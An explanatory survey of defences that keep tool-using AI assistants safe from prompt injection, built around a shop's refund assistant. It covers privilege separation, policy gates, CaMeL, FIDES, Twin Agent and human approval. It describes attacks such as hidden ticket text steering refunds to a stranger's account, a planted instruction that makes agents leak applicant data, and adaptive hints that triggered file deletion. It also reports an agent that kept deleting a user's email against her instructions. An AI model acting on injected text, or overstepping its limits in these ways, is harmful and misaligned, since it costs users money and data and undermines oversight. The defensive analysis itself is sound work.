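Progent controls which calls go through, but in library mode it runs alongside the assistant's own code. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, puts more emphasis on the separation. In its design, the process that runs the assistant cannot access files or run tools, and it can connect only to the model provider and to a second process, the engine. The engine holds the tools and checks each request before acting on it. This closely follows the design of OpenSSH, with the assistant as the unprivileged process.

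Fokou's implementation, OpenParallax, tests the separation every time it starts. The assistant's process tries to write a file, read a known file, connect to an unauthorized address and access the engine. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. This is useful because a misconfigured sandbox would otherwise look the same as a working one until someone attacked it.

The engine's checks have four levels:

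- **Fixed rules** allow or deny a request by its type and target. For example, one rule blocks access to the directory where users keep their login keys.
- **Pattern matching and a small classifier** look for signs of an attack, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it.
- **A separate language model** judges unclear cases. It receives only the requested action, with no conversation history, and by default it makes at most 100 judgments a day.
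- **A person** decides the remaining cases. If nobody responds within five minutes, the engine denies the request.

If a check crashes, the engine blocks the request. It also saves a copy of a file before overwriting or deleting it, so the user can undo a mistake. It cannot recall an email or a payment made through an outside service, and Fokou recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

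To test the engine, Fokou skipped the assistant's model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checks. This simulates an attacker who has complete control over the model. It also ensures that the attacks reach the engine, which didn't happen in earlier tests because the three models that Fokou tried first refused every attack. In the default configuration, the engine blocked 277 of the 280 harmful calls, or 98.9%, and none of 50 legitimate ones. With the classifier active for every type of action, it blocked all 280, but it also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate calls, a false denial rate of 36%. The classifier had learned to recognize hostile text, and it often mistook ordinary emails and file contents for attacks.

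The 98.9% figure probably overstates how well the engine would handle new attacks, because Fokou added rules and 17 attack patterns after early tests revealed gaps and before producing the published results. The zero false denials are also limited evidence, because a system that wrongly refused 5% of legitimate requests would still process 50 of them without an error about 8% of the time.

The separation and the checks also offer different kinds of assurance. If the sandbox works, the assistant's process can't act alone, however well an attacker manipulates the model. But the engine relies partly on the judgment of a separate language model. That model accounted for 73 of the 280 blocked attacks, about 26%, and made the mistakes behind all three attacks that got through. In one of them, it treated the command "env" as harmless because it only reads information, but "env" prints settings in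 which some programs keep passwords and keys.

Fokou acknowledges a further problem with shell access. A compromised model can send one request to write a script and another to run it. The engine checks the command that starts the script but doesn't analyse what the script will do. The shop's assistant avoids this problem because it has no tool that runs programs.

### When permitted refunds add up to £900

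A call can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. The shop's gate will allow a £45 refund for a parcel that arrived, if the customer lies about the delivery and the model requests the refund. It will also allow an email to the right customer that contains somebody else's order details. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent such cases, because the attack stays within the permissions the task needs. Their example is a seller who tricks an assistant into preferring the seller's product over other valid choices.

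These errors cost more when an attacker can repeat them. Suppose a customer has placed one order for £60, and a hostile ticket leads the model to request a £45 refund twenty times. The gate allows all twenty calls because each refund is below £50, is below the order value, and goes to the card that paid. Unless the payment service has its own limit, the customer receives £900 in refunds on a £60 order.

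The rule fails because it considers only the current call and the order, which are the same on the twentieth call as on the first. A gate that always returns the same result for the same call is useful against an attacker who tries different wordings, but here it lets the attacker repeat an approved call. Error messages could also help the attacker. If the gate denies a £900 request and cites the £50 limit, a manipulated model could then request £45.

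To fix this, the gate has to record what it has already allowed. The first rule added to the policy should be that a new refund plus all earlier refunds on the same order can't exceed the order value. The customer above could then get £45 and later £15, but no more.

An attacker with twenty orders could still collect £45 on each, so the shop also needs a limit across orders. Let S be the total that the assistant has refunded in the past 24 hours, a the amount of the new request and L the daily limit. The gate allows the refund without a person only if

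S + a ≤ L.

With a limit of £200 and no earlier refunds that day, four refunds of £45 pass, for a total of £180. The fifth would bring the total to £225, so it goes to a person.

The running total of refunds has to stay accurate when requests arrive together. Suppose the daily limit is £200, the assistant has already refunded £150, and two £45 requests come in at once. If the gate checks both before recording either, it calculates £195 each time and allows both, for a total of £240. The gate should instead reserve each £45 as part of the decision and release it if the payment fails. All copies of the assistant also need to share one total, because four copies with separate totals could refund £800 a day between them.

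Even an accurate daily limit only slows the loss. An attacker who takes £200 a day will have £6,000 after 30 days, so the shop might add a monthly limit or investigate when the total repeatedly reaches the daily limit. A low limit also delays legitimate refunds. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, dozens of customers will be owed refunds on the same day, and most will have to wait for a member of staff. An attacker could cause similar delays by using up the daily limit each morning. Separate limits for each customer make this harder, although an attacker can open several accounts.

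The basic checks in Progent and Parallax don't keep running totals. The conditions in a Progent rule refer only to the arguments of the current call. After a refund, the language model could propose a policy without the refund permission, and the solver would accept it because it narrows the existing policy, but nothing guarantees that the model will propose it. The Parallax engine judges each action independently. Fokou presents this as a strength, since an attacker can't gradually build up the engine's trust in the assistant, and relies on rate limits and quotas to handle floods of individually legitimate actions. The shop could add a running total to either system.

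A cumulative limit is much harder to set on information than on money. Each order lookup may be legitimate, but a thousand of them produce a customer list. The shop could prevent this by limiting lookups per ticket. But a count is a poor measure of what someone can learn, because a calendar, a location history and a contact list may together reveal a relationship that none of them reveals alone. In the work they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the combined use of information to what the original task requires.

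## How can untrusted text be kept from choosing the actions?

A policy gate checks a tool call after the model has produced it. By then, a hostile ticket may have influenced the call. Some designs intervene earlier, so that the model that chooses the actions never receives the ticket, or receives only a small, controlled part of its contents.

### Control flow and data flow

Control flow is which steps a program takes and in what order. Data flow is the movement of values between steps. For the shop's assistant, control flow determines whether a refund happens, and data flow determines which account number goes into the refund request.

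An application can protect its control flow and still lose money through its data flow. Suppose a £40 parcel is late and the card that paid for it has expired. The shop makes an exception to its rule about refunding the original card, and a member of staff asks the assistant to refund order 1207 to the account that the customer gives in the ticket. The assistant makes a plan before it opens the ticket:

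1. Read the ticket.
2. Look up order 1207.
3. Refund the order's value to the account number in the ticket.
4. Email the customer.

The customer is honest but has pasted in a message supposedly from the courier. Hidden text in the message includes a stranger's account number and an instruction to refund £900. Because the host follows the plan, the hidden text can't add another refund or an email to somebody else. The amount comes from the shop's order database, so it stays at £40. But the plan needs an account number from the ticket, and the model may pick the stranger's. If it does, the £40 goes to the wrong person, even though the host runs only the steps that the staff member requested.

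*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection this plan has. The plan the assistant follows can depend only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Protecting the account number requires a separate check on the data.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an application so that untrusted text has little or no influence on which actions the application takes. Each makes the application less flexible than a general-purpose assistant.

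| Pattern | What the model may see | What it may do | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request, but no results | Pick from a fixed list of actions | A hostile request can pick the wrong action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The request while planning, and tool results afterwards | Make the planned calls and fill in their arguments | Hostile results can change the arguments |
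| Map-reduce | One document for each isolated model | Return a restricted value, such as yes or no, for a later step to combine | A hostile document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual model | Privileged model: the request and the names of hidden values. Quarantined model: untrusted text | Privileged model: call tools. Quarantined model: process text | Hostile text can corrupt the hidden values |
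| Code then execute | The request, while writing a program | Write a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Hostile text can corrupt values and affect which of the program's branches runs |
| Context minimization | The request at first, then only the results | Turn the request into a query, then answer from the results | The request still shapes the query, and the results may contain hostile text |

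A staff member might ask an action selector whether a parcel has shipped. The model picks the order lookup, and the host shows the result on the staff member's screen without returning it to the model. Hidden text in a ticket has no effect because the model never receives tickets. But the model can't read the complaint either, so a person has to work out what the customer is owed. If customers type the requests themselves, the list of actions should include only those the shop would let any customer trigger, such as fetching a link to their own last order.

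The refund for order 1207 is an example of plan then execute. Map-reduce would suit a job such as finding out which of the shop's 300 overnight tickets report damaged goods. A separate model reads each ticket and answers yes or no, and ordinary code collects the answers. The author of a hostile ticket can get it onto the list, but could have done that by lying about the damage. The ticket can't change the answers for the other 299, as it might if one model read all the tickets together.

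The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. In the shop, the privileged model would call the quarantined model to find the account number in the ticket. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, would store the answer under a name such as ACCOUNT_1. The privileged model would then request a refund to ACCOUNT_1 without receiving the digits, and the orchestrator would insert them when making the call. The quarantined model has no tools, so it can't act on the hidden text's instructions itself, but the text could still cause it to return the stranger's account number.

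Context minimization deals with hostile requests. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to grant a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The host then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the query results alone.

Developers can combine patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the action selector and context minimization as suitable for a customer service chatbot. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, they list plan then execute, dual model and code then execute. The shop's assistant partly resembles both, since it serves customers but also has to read free text and send email.

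### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, adds a data-flow check to the code-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe how it works. CaMeL would handle the refund on order 1207 as follows.

The privileged model receives the staff member's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in Python:

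```
ticket = read_ticket()
order = look_up_order(1207)
account = quarantined_model("Find the refund account", ticket)
issue_refund(order.value, account)
send_email(order.customer, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

An interpreter then executes the program line by line. The ticket's text goes into a variable that the privileged model never sees. The quarantined model reads that text and returns an account number.

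As the program runs, the interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on. The refund amount came from the order database. The account number came from the quarantined model, which had read the ticket, so the interpreter treats the number as untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's policies. If the shop's policy accepts account numbers only from its own payment records, the interpreter blocks the refund to the stranger. The same policy also delays the honest customer's £40 refund until someone confirms the account another way.

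Policies can also restrict who receives information. CaMeL's interpreter records where an email's contents came from, so a policy could block an email that contains private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read it. This could stop an email to the right customer that contains somebody else's order details, which the shop's gate would allow.

Untrusted text can still influence which part of the program runs. Suppose the program issues a refund if the quarantined model reports that the parcel is lost, and otherwise sends an apology. A customer can then get a refund by claiming that the parcel is lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because the program already contained both branches. The shop should still assume that customers can trigger any branch that depends on a ticket, and set its refund limits accordingly.

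CaMeL also makes programming harder for the model. An ordinary assistant can work out a tool's output format from the output itself, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for output it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool's description, as in the original CaMeL evaluation.

### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate to each other. Suppose the support assistant summarizes a ticket and sends the refund agent a message that begins "Refund this customer" and ends with the summary. The refund agent treats the whole message as its user's instruction, so its privileged model reads text that came from the ticket.

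Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The team had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original programs, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which then wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

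This weakness is general. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can call one another and any tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can include tool output in their messages to one another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, removes that ability. It splits each message into an instruction, which can't depend on any tool's output, and a set of variables that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. Agents send each value with the record of its origin.

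### Tasks where the plan depends on the text

The main objection to these designs is that many tasks can't be planned in advance. If an employee asks the assistant to "deal with this ticket", the right action depends on whether the customer reports a late parcel, a broken lamp or a change of address. A program could have a branch for each of these. But an agent that fixes software has to read a bug report, guess at the cause, run tests, study the failures and guess again, and nobody can write all of those branches beforehand. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue in *Twin Agent* that designs that plan first suit such work poorly.

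In some kinds of work, the right sequence of actions often depends on what the tools return. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) classified 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark this way, but 43% to 44% of the banking and chat tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make a model do.

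Later designs therefore let some information from untrusted text reach the model that chooses the actions. They differ in how they limit it.

### FIDES: labels on everything the model reads

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other label lists who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. For instance, if customer A and the staff may read one order, and customer B and the staff may read another, then for a message based on both orders the list is

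{A, staff} ∩ {B, staff} = {staff},

so the assistant can't email it to either customer.

FIDES checks the labels against a policy before a tool call. Typically, the policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and lets information go only to people permitted to read it.

If a developer added these checks to the plain tool-call loop, reading one ticket would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy would block any refund after that. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in hidden variables. The planning model can pass the variable containing a ticket to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the ticket in a fixed format, such as yes or no. It can also read the whole ticket, but then the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential actions from then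 on.

The fixed format helps with tasks where the plan depends on the text. The planning model might send the question "Does the ticket report a damaged item?" and receive only a yes or no. A hostile ticket can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to email the customer list. FIDES records the format in the answer's label, so the shop could write a policy that allows an action to depend on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted text.

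*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from the FIDES group, adds the option of asking the user to vouch for a piece of text. If the user does, the assistant can read the text in full and still act. This makes open-ended tasks possible, such as working through a to-do list that arrives by email, but it relies on the user being able to recognize a hostile email.

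FIDES doesn't track everything someone could infer from the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the assistant emails the courier only when a confidential note mentions an injury. The courier could then infer the injury from receiving an email, even if the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out too many ordinary actions.

### Restricted data types

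*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a design in which the quarantined model can send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. None of these has room for a written instruction, but a long list of numbers could encode one, so developers should also cap the length of any list the quarantined model sends.

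In the shop, the quarantined model could read a ticket and fill in a form with three fields:

- **Complaint:** late, damaged, wrong item or other
- **Order number:** a whole number
- **Refund requested:** yes or no

The privileged model would choose what to do from the form, which would have no field that could hold the hidden text's argument for a £900 refund. But an account number is also a whole number, so if the developer added a field for one, the stranger's account number would fit the format. Restricted types protect the control flow, but the shop still has to decide which action arguments it will accept from a ticket.

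Jacob and colleagues tried the design on three tasks, including online shopping and scheduling meetings by email. In the shopping task, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In the scheduling task, the privileged model receives a list of proposed times, and the meeting description stays in a hidden variable.

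Bug fixing needs a more elaborate form. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the likely difficulty of the fix, and the file and line number of each suspicious place in the code. A planning model writes three repair plans from this form and a clean copy of the code. A judge that has read the bug report picks the best plan but returns only its number, so a judge that follows instructions in a hostile report can only choose among the three plans.

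An attacker can still supply misleading data. A hostile bug report could point to the wrong file, and a batch of fake reviews could raise a product's median score. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a good form can be difficult to design. The form for bug fixing took considerable testing.

### Twin Agent: hints with a length limit

Hu and colleagues use two agents with nearly the same instructions. The Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but can't perform sensitive actions. The Safe Agent performs those actions but never sees the untrusted text directly. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint in ordinary text of at most 100 characters, or 200 in some of the tests.

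The Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it can give a short hint containing only what is missing for the next step, rather than summarize the whole bug report. For example, the hint might be that the crash occurs when a date is blank, and the Safe Agent can then find the relevant code itself.

Twin Agent protects against injections differently from restricted types. Its 100-character limit leaves little room for the persuasion that, in Hu and colleagues' experience, attackers now need to make a strong model obey. A demand to send £900 to a particular account would still fit. Another model screens each hint for injections, and the Safe Agent has instructions not to treat hints as commands. All of this depends on the judgment of language models, and Hu and colleagues say their design has no formal guarantee.

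### Utility and attack success

Each pair of figures in the table compares an undefended assistant with the defended version. The utility figures come from runs without attacks, except in the Twin Agent bug-fixing test, where the bug reports contained injections. The FIDES utility figures are simple averages across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Design | Test | Model | Utility | Attack success |
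|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as run by Hu and colleagues | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84.3% → 50.0% | 152 attacks → 0 |
| Restricted types (Jacob and colleagues) | Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0.0% |
| Restricted types | Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0.0% |
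| Restricted types | Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0.0% |
| Twin Agent (Hu and colleagues) | Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| Twin Agent | DecodingTrust-Agent (customer records and finance) | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 10.0% → 3.3% |
| Twin Agent | DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% → 93.3% | 26.7% → 3.3% |

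The CaMeL row probably overstates how much the defense reduces task completion. Hu and colleagues were testing CaMeL as a rival to their own design, and to save computing time they let its privileged model make three attempts at a task instead of the default ten. They say this explains why they measured 30.9% while CaMeL's own paper reports about 35%. Both figures are far below the undefended assistant's 61.9%.

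Stronger models seem to lose less utility under CaMeL's restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialist agents. Running CaMeL in every agent reduced utility by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced utility by a further 3.2 points on average.

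The same team ran attacks on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any added defence. The team ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the results show how well it protects control flow, but not how well it would stop the £40 from going to a stranger.

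No attacks succeeded against FIDES, mostly because of its policy checks. When Costa and colleagues added the same checks to an ordinary assistant, no attacks succeeded against it either, but its average utility fell from about 84% to 42%. Hidden variables and the quarantined model raised utility to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's utility advantage over the ordinary assistant with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a hostile message and acting on it.

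The result also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real shop couldn't do this because it doesn't know where attackers will put their text. If the shop labelled customers' names as trusted, an attacker could write instructions in the name field and FIDES would treat them as trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind are unfair to the defended designs. The defended assistant has to finish each task without breaking its policy or asking for help, while the undefended one runs as if a person had approved everything it did. In practice, many companies would require a person to approve an undefended assistant's consequential actions, and the figures leave out that work.

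### How far the later designs handle long tasks

Bug fixing is the best test of the objection about planning. Hu and colleagues tried a strict version of the dual-model pattern, in which the agent that edits the code receives nothing from the bug report. The agent fixed none of the 232 bugs because it didn't know what was wrong. Restricted types worked better. In Jacob and colleagues' test, an agent using them fixed 45.0% of 180 bugs, about a third fewer than the 68.3% fixed by the undefended agent. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to details in bug reports that don't fit into the restricted types.

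Twin Agent did about as well as the undefended agent but cost roughly twice as much to run. Its 1.3-point advantage is a difference of three bugs and is probably noise. On AgentDojo, utility on the chat tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a drop that isn't visible in the overall result. There are only 21 chat tasks, but they are among those that most often require the assistant to read something before deciding what to do.

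This flexibility weakens security. Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent against an attacker who knew how it worked. They used an automated search to find hints that might make the Safe Agent delete a file or insert a secret code, then wrote bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy those hints word for word. The Explore Agent always did so, and the Safe Agent took the harmful action in 11 of the 232 runs (4.7%).

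When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 runs five times each, none of the attacks succeeded again, so the original successes were probably due to chance and not to a weakness in those particular cases. Even so, an attacker who filed 15 hostile bug reports, each with an independent 4.7% chance of success, would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once.

An attacker who adapts over several steps might do better than the ones Hu and colleagues tested. They left such attacks out because of the cost. An Explore Agent under an attacker's control could send a new hint at every step, so 50 steps would allow up to 5,000 characters of persuasion. Longer hints also increased both utility and the attack success rate in a small test with length limits from 50 to 200 characters.

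Both bug-fixing tests also make the problem easier by treating the bug report as the only untrusted text. The agents that edit the code read the project's files and test output directly. A real project often includes code from outsiders, and a hostile comment in one of those files would reach the editing agent without passing through a form or a hint. So the two designs only partly answer the objection for software work. Restricted types keep written instructions out of the handover but prevent many repairs. Twin Agent avoids that loss, but it depends on models resisting short attacks.

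The shop has an easier problem, because most tickets fall into a few categories and each category leads to a short, predictable plan. A form with three fields would probably cover most tickets with little loss of utility. The privileged model could handle late parcels and broken lamps. The host could send staff any ticket marked "other" and any refund that needs an account number from the ticket.

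## When should a person approve an action, and what makes the approval hold?

Some requests, such as a refund to an account number that comes from a ticket, still need a person's approval. Approval protects the shop only if the person can tell what the request will do and the executor then does exactly that.

### Which actions merit approval

Staff will stop reading approval requests if every action needs one, but a serious mistake can go through if too few actions do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong.

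For payments and messages, it also matters who the recipient is and whether the request is new. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that repeated approvals for one recipient could become a standing permission, while messages to new recipients would still need approval. The shop could sort its actions as follows.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Value, recipient and novelty | Decision |
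|---|---|---|---|
| Read the open ticket or look up the customer's order | Nothing to undo | Routine, and the information stays with staff | Allow |
| Email the customer on the order | No | Known recipient, usually little at stake | Allow |
| Refund up to £50 to the card that paid | Not reliably | Small amount, known recipient | Allow |
| Refund over £50 to the card that paid | Not reliably | Larger amount, known recipient | Ask |
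| Refund to a new account because the card has expired | Rarely | New recipient, whatever the amount | Ask |
| Any other refund to a new account, or email to an address not on the order | Rarely | New recipient and no business reason | Deny |

The expired-card refund is an exception to the shop's earlier policy, which denied all refunds to other accounts.

If a job never requires an action, denying it is better than asking a person to approve it. Yan had people supervise a simulated personal assistant, and some of them first wrote rules for it. Every request to read private data went beyond the assigned task, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. But 23 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests.

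The gate should determine when an action needs a person's approval, because a model may act without requesting it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### A £60 refund, step by step

Suppose a £60 parcel never arrived and the customer's card has expired. The ticket lists a new account ending in 4417, and the model requests a refund to that account. A sound approval would work like this.

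1. The gate fills in every value in the request and stores the result where the model can't edit it.
2. The approval screen shows the exact amount, order and account, and warns that the shop has never paid this account before. Ordinary software builds the screen from the stored request and the shop's records, without using the model's summary.
3. Aisha, a member of staff, signs in. The gate checks that she may approve a refund of this size and records her name.
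4. When she approves, the gate issues an approval that contains an expiry time and a digest of the request. A digest is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one.
5. Just before paying, the executor computes the digest again. If it matches and the approval is still valid, the executor marks the approval as used and pays.
6. If nobody responds within, say, an hour, the gate denies the request.

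Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend that the approval screen take its details from a trusted record, not from the agent's paraphrase, and quote the user's original instructions so that the approver doesn't have to remember them. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes a system in which each approval applies to the exact bytes that will run and works only once. Jing added both rules after tests defeated earlier versions. If nobody answers a request, the system denies it and attaches no individual's name to the denial.

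To understand why the digest matters, consider a simpler design that only marks request 318 as "approved", and lets the model edit pending requests.

- At 10:02, Aisha reads "£60 to account ending 4417" and approves.
- At 10:03, the model follows hidden text in the ticket and changes the account to a stranger's, ending in 9920.
- At 10:04, the executor finds that request 318 has approval and pays the stranger.

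Aisha's name is now on a payment she never saw. With binding, the executor pays only if

H(r′) = H(r),

where H computes the digest, r is the request Aisha approved and r′ is the request about to run. The new account number changes the digest, so the executor refuses and the gate has to ask again.

The digest must cover the actual values. In a dual-model design, the privileged model's request may contain the name ACCOUNT_1 instead of the account number. If the gate computed the digest from that name, an attacker could change the stored number without changing the digest. For an email, the digest should cover the contents of any attachment as well as its file name.

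Binding an approval to a request's digest doesn't by itself prevent reuse, because a second copy of the request has the same digest. On a £120 order, someone could use one approval for a £60 payment twice without exceeding the order value. A retry after a lost reply doesn't need a second approval, because it uses the original payment identifier.

Expiry limits the risk that the facts have changed since the approval. For example, a colleague might have sent a replacement parcel. The gate should also repeat its own checks just before payment.

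### What the approver needs to see

Even the exact text of a request may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a command that normally deletes old build files and recompiles the program. It does this in one project, but in another the project's own settings make it delete the source code.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports the effects to a language model, which decides whether to keep or reverse them. In tests that hid harmful behaviour inside ordinary-looking tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. A shop can't test a payment this way, because reversing changes on its own computer wouldn't bring the money back. It can still work out some effects from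 its records, such as the customer's total refunds this month.

An action's effects can also depend on earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent later asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an approval prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal the problem.

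The team tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
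| Same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the relevant events | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement also didn't help when harm depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

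### Do people read frequent prompts?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, approve 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't establish that people are careless. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of requests, only one percentage point fewer than someone who approves everything without reading it. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but suspects that users often approve by reflex, because they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. That comparison is also weak evidence of carelessness, since people have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command.

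Planting a harmful request is a better test of human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

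This is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands, though the rates may not apply elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automated reviewer. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many prompts, but it could partly reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

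The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did better than Anthropic's testers, but they judged only 12 requests, half of which were harmful. A shop's staff might go months without a hostile request, so they have less reason to stay alert.

Frequent approval prompts can lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Uninformative prompts, which showed commands instead of their effects, contributed to 31. These counts can't show how often either practice leads to harm, because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong.

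### When agents approve one another's requests

Separation of duties is the rule that no party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. It comes from accounting, where the clerk who enters a payment shouldn't be able to release it. In the shop, the model proposes the £60 refund and Aisha approves it. But if Aisha also started the task, she could write a false ticket and approve a payment to a friend. The shop could require a second member of staff to approve large refunds.

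Giving the shop's approvals to another agent has a flaw. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can in effect do so by routing them through each other. If the support assistant sends an approval agent the request with the ticket attached, the same hidden text may fool both. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of bad requests would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but they would still miss 10% if the same tickets fooled both.

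Delegation can also make an agent's request look like a user's instruction, as it did with the CaMeL agents. Anthropic therefore has its automated reviewer check a task when one Claude Code agent hands it to another, while it is still clear that an agent chose the task. Surapani and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that coordinates others should not count as a trusted decision-maker.

The shop should therefore let only signed-in staff issue approvals, and no agent should have access to their accounts. Otherwise, an assistant that controlled Aisha's browser could click "approve" itself. Jing's tests did not cover collusion between agents, so they don't show how well that system would resist it.

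### Narrower permissions or an automated reviewer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or control.

Narrower permissions reduce the number of approval prompts without relying on a model's judgment. But fixed rules are less flexible, so they will block some legitimate work, and somebody has to maintain them. People also find it hard to commit to rules in advance. Yan compared three designs in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task.

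| Design | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model reviews actions and refers some to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person writes four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope requests they received, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked to approve every action. Selection may explain part of this gap, since rule-writers who strongly opposed an action could block it in advance and never receive the prompt. A user might also have wanted some of the actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance, so approving them wasn't necessarily careless.

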